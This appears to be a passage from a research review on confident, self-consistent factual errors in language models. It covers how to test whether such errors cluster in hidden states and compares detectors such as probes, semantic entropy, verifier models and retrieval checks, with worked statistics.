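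The choice of layer affects what the clusters represent. In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) asked four models (1 to 9 billion parameters) 2,256 questions whose answers recur, such as a person's country of citizenship. For each answer and layer, Rana averaged the hidden states at the last token of the prompt over all questions that received that answer. At layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B, 32% of new questions had a hidden state closest to the average for the answer the model gave. This share rose to 71% at layer 15 and eventually to 94%. The other models showed similar jumps between 62% and 71% of the way through the network.

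After the jump, hidden states group by answer, whether or not the answer is right. If a model outputs "Argentina" whenever it is uncertain about a South American writer's country, the Argentina cluster will contain many errors. That group is real, but it could be found from the answers alone. Testing whether hidden states add information requires comparing wrong answers with right ones that name the same country. The layer should be chosen before checking which answers are wrong, because testing more layers makes a chance result more likely.

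A few dimensions of the raw hidden states can dominate the distances between them, so Rana whitened the states after using principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce them to their 128 main directions of variation. A clustering algorithm can then group the states in the exploration half. The most common algorithm, k-means, starts with $k$ centres, assigns each state to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its states, and repeats until the assignments stop changing.

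The algorithm returns $k$ clusters even if the data have no real clusters, which was one weakness of the evidence for hallucination basins. Researchers can choose $k$ without the right-or-wrong labels by finding the value that gives the most similar clusters on different random subsets. Finally, they assign each answer in the test half to the nearest centre and count the errors in each cluster.

### Twenty errors where chance predicts five

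Suppose the test half contains 1,000 confident answers, of which 100 are wrong, about the rate that Huang and colleagues found for the assistant version of LLaMA-3.1-8B. One cluster has 50 answers, and 20 are wrong. If errors were spread at random, we would expect 5, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{50\times0.1\times0.9\times\frac{950}{999}}\approx2.07$$

The last fraction corrects for drawing 50 answers from a finite set of 1,000. The cluster's error count is $(20-5)/2.07$, or about seven, standard deviations above the expected count. The probability of getting this many errors by chance is less than one in a hundred million.

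Luck is therefore not the explanation, but a hard topic could be. Suppose all 50 answers name capitals of provinces and states, and the 1,000 answers include 100 of this kind, with 40 wrong. Any 50 of them would contain about 20 errors, so the cluster shows only that the hidden states reflect what a question is about. To allow for this, we can calculate the expected number of errors from the topics in the cluster:

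$$E=\sum_t n_t\,\frac{w_t}{N_t}$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of the cluster's answers on topic $t$, $N_t$ is the number of answers on that topic in the whole set, and $w_t$ is how many of those $N_t$ answers are wrong. In this case $E=50\times40/100=20$, which equals the number of errors in the cluster, so there is no excess. If the set instead had 200 answers about capitals, with 30 wrong, $E$ would be 7.5, and the cluster's 20 errors would still be 5.7 standard deviations above it.

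Even then, a narrower topic might explain the excess, such as capitals that are not the largest city. The comparison should also match answers by how well known their subjects are. Matching cannot help if a cluster contains every question on its topic, because no similar questions remain outside the cluster. Clustering the questions by their text alone provides another check. If the errors are just as concentrated in those clusters, the hidden states add no information about where errors occur. The single-centre result of Cho and colleagues gives reason to expect that topic explains much of the clustering.

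Testing more clusters makes it more likely that at least one will have many errors by chance. In a cluster of 50, 10 errors would be twice the expected number, which happens by chance about 2% of the time. With 20 such clusters, the chance that at least one has 10 or more errors is about one in three. The simplest correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of clusters. For 20 clusters, this gives a threshold of 0.25%, which a cluster of 50 needs at least 12 errors to meet.

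Shuffling the labels within each topic accounts for both differences in error rates between topics and the number of clusters tested. A researcher randomly reassigns the labels "right" and "wrong" within each topic, finds the cluster with the largest excess of errors, and repeats this 1,000 times. If only 10 of the shuffled sets have a largest excess at least as great as the real one, the result is significant at about the 1% level. In the example with 100 answers about capitals, the shuffled sets would also have about 20 errors in the cluster, so the real count would not be unusual.

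A control that uses shuffled data must repeat every step that could have adapted to the real data. *FailureScope* (2026) grouped 1,253 difficult tasks, mainly by which of 18 models failed them, into 25 clusters with a silhouette coefficient of only 0.119. Its control shuffled the models' results 1,000 times but kept the clusters found in the real data instead of clustering each shuffled set again. Those clusters will fit the real data better than shuffled data even if neither contains groups.

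A negative result can also be misleading, because small groups are hard to detect. A cluster with 4 wrong answers out of 10 has the same error rate as the cluster of 50, but among 100 clusters of 10 we would expect about one like it by chance. In Ali's simulations, a different test detected a common cause at most a quarter of the time when the cause affected only nine questions.

### The FalseCite clusters

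One attempt to cluster hallucinations illustrates several of these problems. In *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis*, Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) built FalseCite, a set of 82,000 false claims, many paired with invented citations. Adding a randomly chosen citation raised the share of hallucinated responses from 62% to 78% in Falcon-7B and from 35% to 53% in Mistral-7B. They then used PCA to reduce hidden states from hallucinated and other responses to 100 dimensions, and clustered them with k-means. They report that the clustering "does not reveal any obvious pattern", although two clusters seemed to have a slightly higher hallucination rate.

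Even that slight difference is hard to trust, because Mao and colleagues used the hallucination labels to choose the number of clusters. They scored each cluster by how far its hallucination rate was from 0% or 100%, whichever was closer, and chose the $k$ with the lowest average score. This rule favours small clusters. Suppose half of all states come from hallucinated responses and we assign states to clusters at random. Clusters of 100 will score about 46 on average, clusters of four about 31, and clusters of one exactly 0. The average score therefore falls as $k$ grows, even though the clusters are random.

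The way the researchers selected layers may have distorted the results more. They took states from only five layers for each hallucinated response, choosing layers where attention correlated with the hallucination labels, but used all 32 layers for the other responses. When plotted, the states formed a horn shape that followed the layers, so a cluster probably consists largely of states from neighbouring layers. If there were 100 hallucinated responses and 100 others, and all five selected layers were among the last ten, those ten layers would supply 500 hallucinated states and 1,000 others, a hallucination rate of 33%. The earlier layers would have a rate of 0%. A cluster of late-layer states would then look like a region of hallucination purely because of the sampling.

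The labels were also noisy. GPT-4.1 assigned them, and it was right 75.2% of the time when Mao and colleagues checked it on HaluEval. The researchers also did not select responses by confidence, so even a clear cluster would not have shown that confident errors form groups.

### Pictures that exaggerate clusters

Researchers often present clusters of hidden states in a two-dimensional picture made with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that such a picture cannot show how well separated the clusters are in the original data. The method starts by computing how likely point $j$ is to be a neighbour of point $i$:

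$$P_{j|i}=\frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the points and $\sigma_i$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. If we add the same constant $C$ to every squared distance, the numerator and every term in the denominator shrink by the same factor, $e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}$, which cancels, so the picture does not change.

Suppose that points in the same cluster are 1 apart and points in different clusters are 3 apart. The silhouette coefficient is $(3-1)/3=0.67$, which indicates clear separation. Adding 1,000 to the squared distances makes the distances 31.64 and 31.76 and lowers the coefficient to 0.004, but t-SNE can still draw the same two separate clusters. Hidden states are especially prone to this mismatch between the coefficient and the plot, because random variation across thousands of dimensions adds a similar amount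 to every squared distance.

t-SNE can also hide clusters. Bergam and colleagues drew points from two groups that t-SNE separated correctly, then removed the separation by adding one point at the centre. They also found that changing the distances among 200 equally spaced points by about 1% produced strikingly different plots.

A t-SNE plot can help locate possible groups of errors, but the evidence for them has to come from distances and error counts in the original representation space. Colouring the points by whether each answer was right or wrong is not enough, because a cluster full of errors may just be a hard topic.

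### Groups that need no hidden states

The clearest groups of language-model errors so far have been found in models' output. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) presents simple learned text filters that recognise faulty code. When Qwen-7B wrote programs in MLIR, a language used inside compilers, three filters caught 51.7% of its errors. One filter, which only checked for three nonexistent operators, matched 35% of the errors.

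*Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (2025) looks for new factual errors by searching passages similar in meaning to ones the model has already failed on. The search found 26.7% more errors than AutoBencher, an earlier automated method. We would expect this if factual errors are concentrated in certain subjects. However, both methods look for all errors, confident or not, and errors could be concentrated in hard subjects even if the model was not confident in any of them.

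One can test a suspected group of confident errors in the same way, without clustering. To test whether Qwen3-8B confuses capitals with largest cities, one could ask it for the capital of every state and province. If it does confuse them, confident errors should be more common where the largest city is not the capital, as in Saskatchewan, than in equally well-known places where it is, and most of them should name the largest city.

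## How to catch a single confident error

Someone who asks Qwen3-8B for the capital of Saskatchewan has only one answer to check. The model assigns high probability to the wrong answer, "Saskatoon", and would give it again on a second attempt, so a warning has to come from the model's hidden states or from outside the model.

### Errors that survive in larger models

Tan and colleagues measured how common such errors are in nine assistant models from the Qwen2.5 family (3 to 72 billion parameters) and the Llama 3 family (1 to 70 billion). They asked questions from TriviaQA and SciQ and counted a wrong answer as self-consistent only if all 15 samples agreed with it. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common.

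Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of the errors that remain. But the counts don't show that larger models make the same mistakes as smaller ones. A larger model might correct many of a smaller one's self-consistent errors but repeat the same wrong answer on other questions, where the smaller model's wrong answers varied, leaving the total unchanged.

To test whether detectors can catch these errors, Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each model and dataset. The two sets matched in their number of errors and their number of right answers, but in one set all the errors were self-consistent and in the other none were. They tried four kinds of detector. One used the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Another, called P(True), used the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether its own answer was correct. The other two were semantic entropy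 and a probe on the hidden state of the last token. The table gives AUROC values for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Detector | SciQ, self-consistent | SciQ, inconsistent | TriviaQA, self-consistent | TriviaQA, inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
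| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

Every detector also did worse on self-consistent errors in the other three models, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B, answer probability scored 0.46 on SciQ, so the model gave these errors slightly more probability than it gave right answers. Probes did best, scoring 0.75 to 0.86 on the dataset they were trained on and 0.69 to 0.79 on the other one. These scores are higher than those of Cheang and colleagues' probes on associated errors, perhaps because self-consistent errors also include stable guesses about subjects the model knows little about.

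### Why more samples do not help

Semantic entropy was the best of the three methods that need no training on inconsistent errors, and it became useless on self-consistent ones. The definition of the AUROC explains why. If $U$ is a detector's score, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\mathbb{P}(U_{\text{wrong}}>U_{\text{right}})+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{P}(U_{\text{wrong}}=U_{\text{right}})$$

When all samples agree, the entropy is 0, the lowest possible value. If this holds for every wrong answer, no wrong answer can score above a right one, and the first term is 0. The second term is half the share of right answers that are also unanimous, so the AUROC cannot exceed 0.5. Llama's 0.46 on SciQ is what we would expect if 92% of its right answers were unanimous. A few measured scores are slightly above 0.5, probably because Tan and colleagues computed the entropy from ten new samples instead of the fifteen that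 defined the errors, and the new samples can include an answer with a different meaning.

Drawing more samples would hardly help. At temperature 0.5, the odds of Saskatoon against its runner-up are about 6,000 to 1, so it would take about 4,000 samples to have an even chance of seeing the runner-up. A higher temperature brings out alternatives sooner, and *HACK* counted fewer certain hallucinations in Mistral models at temperature 1 than at 0.5, but it also makes right answers vary more. EigenScore, a method described in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), has the same weakness as sampling because it measures how much the hidden states differ across sampled answers, and these are identical when every sample has the same text.

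A model's answers can agree and still be wrong. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets nearly half of the unanimous answers were wrong. Ganesh and colleagues tested four common detectors on TruthfulQA and found that all four scores were significantly related to whether an answer stayed the same when the prompt changed, but none was significantly related to whether it was right, although two came close. It is still common to treat agreement as a good sign. For example, *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detectors, takes low semantic entropy to suggest factual grounding.

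*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found the same problem in a larger model, GPT-4.1, using 50 samples per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options. At least 80% of the samples agreed on 77% of the questions, and the majority answer was wrong on 48% of those. The majority answer was wrong on 52% of all questions, so strong agreement gave a user almost no information about whether an answer was right. In a smaller test on Claude Opus 4.7, with ten samples for each of 48 questions, 36% of the answers with high agreement were wrong, though some of these may be faults in the answer key.

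Changing the question can reveal more than repeating it. When Ding reordered the options, GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content in every order for only 56% of questions, so some of its apparent certainty was a preference for a position in the list. For an open question, such as the one about Saskatchewan, one can change the wording instead.

In long answers, one false claim can make the next look more certain. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared the first false claim in a run of false claims with the ones directly after it, in Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The later claims were far more numerous, and their semantic entropy was about 30% lower. Entropy may also fall for later true claims, since they have more text to build on, but a fixed entropy threshold would still miss more of the later errors.

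### A second model reads the answer

Tan and colleagues therefore brought in a second model, the verifier. It reads the question and the first model's answer, and a separate probe estimates from its hidden states whether the answer is wrong. If $s^{\mathcal M}$ is the error score from the first model's probe and $s^{\mathcal V}$ the score from the verifier's, the combined score is

$$s=(1-\lambda)\,s^{\mathcal M}+\lambda\,s^{\mathcal V}$$

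The weight $\lambda$ is set to the value that works best on held-out data. If the first probe gave Saskatoon an error score of 0.2 and the verifier's probe gave it 0.9, a weight of 0.5 would give a combined score of 0.55.

For self-consistent errors, the verifier raised the AUROC by 0.01 to 0.08 when training and test questions came from the same dataset, and by 0.05 to 0.10 when they came from different ones. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, the AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.87. Tan and colleagues also compared verifiers for answers from Qwen2.5-7B, whose own probe scored 0.825 on self-consistent errors in SciQ.

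| Verifier | Best weight $\lambda$ | Verifier's probe alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |

With Qwen2.5-72B, the best weighting excluded Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states. Even the 3-billion-parameter models did almost as well as Qwen2.5-7B when they read its answers. If Qwen2.5-7B had private information that its answers were wrong, a probe on its own states should have had a clear advantage. Most of what the probe detected, such as how obscure the subject was, must therefore have been available to any model that read the question and the answer. This is one model on one dataset, but it counts against the idea that a confident error usually comes with a hidden sign of the truth.

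A verifier can also help without any trained probe. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how improbable the second model $v$ finds the first model's answer $\hat y$ of $T$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{CMP}=\exp\Big(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_v(\hat y_t\mid x,\hat y_{<t})\Big)$$

This cross-model perplexity (CMP) is 50 if the verifier assigns a one-token answer a probability of 0.02, and 1.1 if the probability is 0.9. Gorbett and Jana tested pairs of assistant models with up to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, CMP had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.60 for the answering model's own entropy. On TriviaQA without supporting text, the model's own entropy did slightly better than CMP (0.78 against 0.75).

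The CMP score rises sharply when only the first model is wrong, but barely rises when the verifier shares the error. When Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral-7B's answers on TriviaQA with supporting text, the AUROC fell to 0.42, while Mistral's own entropy scored 0.85. Having the verifier answer the question itself and comparing the two answers takes more computation, but worked at least as well on every benchmark. On school mathematics problems, this method scored 0.90, compared with 0.62 for CMP.

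Combining two measures, how much a model disagrees with itself and how much it disagrees with other models, seems to help detect errors in most cases. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), the combination raised AUROC for four of five assistant models on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions. Qwen2.5-7B gained the most, from 0.65 to 0.75, while Llama-3.1-8B's score fell by 0.01.

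A stronger model can also be used to correct a weaker one while it is still generating an answer. Chakrabarti compared the two models' probabilities at each token. Where they diverged most, Chakrabarti changed the weaker model's distribution to suppress the tokens with an unusual gap. This cut unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. Chakrabarti attributes the effect to reducing a kind of risk that a model cannot detect in itself, but the correction uses the stronger model's probabilities, so part of the gain may come from that model's knowledge.

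### Whether two models make the same mistake

A verifier is useful only if it doesn't share the error. Tan and colleagues report that self-consistent errors seldom overlap between models. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. But Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that models share errors far more often than chance predicts. They compared 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% for random choice. On the second, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

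The two results can both be true because they cover different sets of questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, whereas Tan and colleagues counted every self-consistent error of one model, including errors on questions that the other answered correctly. Suppose Llama-3.1-70B made a self-consistent error on 16% of the questions in Tan and colleagues' set, and it was the same error in 60% of these cases. The overlap would be $0.16\times0.6=9.6\%$.

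Even a 9.6% overlap suggests that the errors have some common cause, because two models would almost never produce the same wrong name by chance in open answers. For someone checking an answer, though, Tan and colleagues' figure is the relevant one, since it measures how often a verifier of this kind would repeat the mistake. In multiple-choice tests, however, one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest, which can push agreement above 33% without any shared false memory.

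In Kim, Garg and colleagues' data, more accurate models shared more errors, even after allowing for developer and architecture. Ding found signs of shared errors specifically when models were confident. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10, compared with about 5 expected from a shuffled comparison. Each model's samples usually agreed strongly on these answers. With Claude Opus 4.7, the overlap was 6 of 12, which could be chance.

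*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* shows how much a different kind of verifier can be expected to help. If two models wrongly accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of false claims, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

$$\mathrm{FA}=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, but halving both error rates at the original correlation reduces it to 4.2%. In tests of 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, choosing the second model from another family lowered the correlation by the same amount with one type of probe. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly.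 The verifier's accuracy therefore seems to matter more than whether it comes from a different family.

Checking for contradictions can prove that two models share some errors, even without knowing the right answers. If both accept that 61 is less than 72 and also that it is greater than 72, they must share an error. But if both accept Saskatoon as the capital of Saskatchewan and reject Regina, they contradict neither themselves nor each other, so the check misses their error. On three of the datasets, such consistent reversals made up 23% to 73% of the false claims that both models' probes accepted. A detector trained to find shared errors among accepted claims had an average AUROC of 0.82 on familiar datasets but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones.

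### What shared errors suggest about their origin

If separately trained models give the same unusual wrong answer, the most likely cause is something they share, and most large models learn from much the same public text. Shared errors therefore fit the view that models recall a false association from their training data. An error that only one model makes suggests a cause in that model's own training. For example, the model may have lacked the capacity to store two facts separately, or post-training may have turned a weak preference into a firm one. Tan and colleagues found little overlap between models' self-consistent errors, which suggests that many of these errors are specific to one model.

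*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined open-ended answers in which models wrote code in the programming language Rust that referred to things that do not exist. Of the errors involving modules, 55% occurred in more than one model, compared with 25% of other errors. The study suggests that gaps in the training data lead different models to similar confusions about modules, while other errors depend more on the context. A gap alone would not determine which name a model invents, so the models must also tend to name modules in similar ways.

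*Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested models on made-up concepts, which none of them could have learned about. Each of 13 assistant models wrote multiple-choice questions about such concepts and marked one option as correct. When other models, or the same model in a new session, answered these questions, they picked the marked option 54% of the time, against 25% by chance. When the question-writing model first wrote a paragraph about the concept, they picked it 86% of the time, even though the answering model never saw the paragraph.

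Some answers could be guessed from their length, because the marked option was often the longest after such a paragraph, but no simple rule the researchers tried explained the full effect. Older models such as GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, did little better than chance, while base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B did about as well as the assistants. Zhou and colleagues infer that the effect comes from pretraining text. That is plausible, though the older models may just have been worse at choosing among lettered options. The experiment shows only that models tend to pick the same inventions from a list, not that they would produce the same ones unprompted.

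Shared errors can have other causes. Developers sometimes train one model on another's output, and Kim, Garg and colleagues found more agreement between models from the same company. A faulty answer key also makes all the models that answer correctly appear to share an error. To trace a particular error to pretraining, one would need to find the false association in the pretraining text and show that models trained without that text do not make the error.

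### Distance from familiar states

Another family of detectors asks how unusual a hidden state is. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) defines the Mahalanobis distance score for a state $h$ as

$$U_{\mathrm{MD}}=(h-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the training states and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary in each direction. Suppose the states vary along one direction with a variance of 4 and along another with a variance of 0.25. A state 2 units from the average scores $4/4=1$ if it lies along the first direction, but $4/0.25=16$ along the second, where such a distance is rare. A relative version subtracts the same score computed for general text. As *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) explains, this separates what is new to the task from what is rare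 in any text.

These distances seem to work best when used token by token. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) computed them for individual tokens at every layer and trained a linear regression on the results. This worked much better than one distance for the whole answer and, across eleven datasets, beat earlier methods at deciding which answers to withhold. The regression performed worse on data unlike its training set. It also learns from labelled errors, so the result does not show that distance alone indicates falsehood.

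Nearest-neighbour scores measure the distance from a state to its $\kappa$th closest neighbour, so a state in a crowded area gets a low score. They require no assumption about the overall shape of the data. *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026) uses these scores to separate informative steps of a model's reasoning from noise before looking for hallucinations. Its proof assumes that informative steps have many close neighbours and noisy steps have few. Steps that repeat the same false premise could also have many close neighbours.

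All these scores measure unfamiliarity, so they can miss a confident error about something familiar. A question about a Canadian province and an answer naming a Canadian city should produce ordinary hidden states, and Cheang and colleagues found the states behind associated errors scattered among those for facts. Distance should work better for guesses about obscure people. Some methods combine the distance with the model's output uncertainty, but the combined score is still low when both are low.

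For answers based on retrieved documents, *Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG* (2025) compares the hidden states of the prompt, which includes the documents, with those of the response. A large distance suggests that the response departs from the documents. The method was competitive with others even when tuned on a different task, but it can't detect errors in the documents themselves because it only tests whether the response is faithful to them.

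### Flagging invented names as they appear

Most answers in ordinary use are longer than one name. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes that score each token while the model writes. They had Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral assistants of 7 to 70 billion parameters write detailed answers full of names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and labelled each item as supported or not. The researchers trained a linear probe near the end of the network to predict these labels. They gave each item the highest score of any of its tokens, since in a phrase such as "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong.

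A stronger version also trained LoRA adapters, which are small weight matrices added to the network. The table shows results for two Llama models. "Caught" is the share of unsupported items that the probe flagged when it wrongly flagged 10% of supported ones.

| Test and detector | 8B, AUROC | 8B, caught | 70B, AUROC | 70B, caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers, semantic entropy | 0.72 | 27% | 0.71 | 39% |
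| Long answers, linear probe | 0.85 | 59% | 0.87 | 65% |
| Long answers, probe with adapters | 0.89 | 68% | 0.90 | 72% |
| TriviaQA, token entropy | 0.94 | 86% | 0.84 | 55% |
| TriviaQA, linear probe | 0.92 | 76% | 0.95 | 86% |
| TriviaQA, probe with adapters | 0.97 | 91% | 0.98 | 95% |

The probes outperformed uncertainty measures by a wide margin on long answers, but on short questions, plain entropy beat the linear probe in the smaller model. The probes also transferred between models. Applying one model's probe to another model's text typically lowered the AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.04, which again suggests that the probes detect something any capable reader could find.

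None of these figures is specific to confident errors, because Obeso and colleagues did not select items by probability. They also designed their probes to detect invented entities, and they warn that many errors assert a false relationship between real ones. Calling Saskatoon the capital of Saskatchewan is an error of this kind. The probes might still catch such errors, since they had some success with other kinds, reaching 0.87 on wrong answers to mathematics problems in the larger model.

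Obeso and colleagues also used the probes to make a model decline to answer when a token's score was too high. On SimpleQA, Llama-3.3-70B was then right more often when it did answer, but reducing hallucinations substantially also eliminated about half of its correct answers. They don't yet consider the probes reliable enough for practical use.

### Checking against sources

A search would quickly show whether a model has named the wrong capital of Saskatchewan. Retrieval is the only kind of check that uses evidence that doesn't come from a model's training. Alansari and Luqman contrast it with self-consistency methods, which fail when a model is overconfident. Systems such as SAFE and FActScore split an answer into separate claims, retrieve evidence for each and have a model judge whether the evidence supports the claim. Checking long answers this way is slow and expensive because one sentence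 can contain tens of claims, and each may need several searches.

The labelling system that Obeso and colleagues used, Claude 4 Sonnet with web search, also makes mistakes. When they tested it on paraphrased Wikipedia passages with known errors inserted, it found 729 of the 904 errors (81%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. On a random sample of 50 items from real answers, its labels matched a human's 84% of the time.

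The inserted errors may have been easier to find than natural ones, because a Wikipedia article contained the truth in every case. For an obscure person, there may be no source. Obeso and colleagues counted items with insufficient information as hallucinated, so a true but poorly documented statement would be wrongly labeled a hallucination. If the error is a popular misconception, the search may return pages that repeat it.

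### When most alarms are false

A detector's usefulness also depends on how many errors there are to find. Suppose a model gives 1,000 confident answers and 50 are wrong. A detector that catches 60% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of right answers will flag 30 of the 50 errors and 95 of the 950 right answers. Only 30 of its 125 alarms are correct:

$$\frac{0.6\times50}{0.6\times50+0.1\times950}=\frac{30}{125}=24\%$$

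These rates are realistic, since they are close to those of the linear probe for Llama-3.1-8B on long answers and fairly close to those of Tan and colleagues' combined probe. The combined probe has an AUROC of 0.87 on Llama's self-consistent errors. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, it would catch about 61% of those errors at a false-alarm rate of 10%. The model's own probe, with an AUROC of 0.79, would catch about 45%.

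A larger share of the same detector's alarms are correct when errors are more common. In Huang and colleagues' main results, about a quarter of the confident answers from the assistant version of Mistral-7B were wrong. With 250 errors in 1,000 answers, the detector would raise 225 alarms, and 150 of them (67%) would be correct. With 26 errors, about the rate for the base version of LLaMA-3.1-8B, only 14% of alarms would be correct. Changes to training that make confident errors rarer therefore make the remaining ones harder to find. With 50 errors, a detector that catches 60% of them could flag no more than 3.2% of the correct answers if half its alarms are to be correct.

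A check that takes more resources can be run only on the answers that a less demanding check has flagged. If the web search above examined only the 125 flagged answers and performed as it did on the inserted errors, it would flag 24 of the 30 real errors and 15 of the 95 right answers. About 62% of the answers it flagged would then be real errors, and it would take an eighth of the searches needed to check everything. Searching for all 1,000 answers would catch 40 errors but raise 150 false alarms. The calculation assumes that the two checks fail independently, which is optimistic because obscure subjects probably make both less reliable. Even if they did fail independently, the two checks together would miss 26 of the 50 errors.
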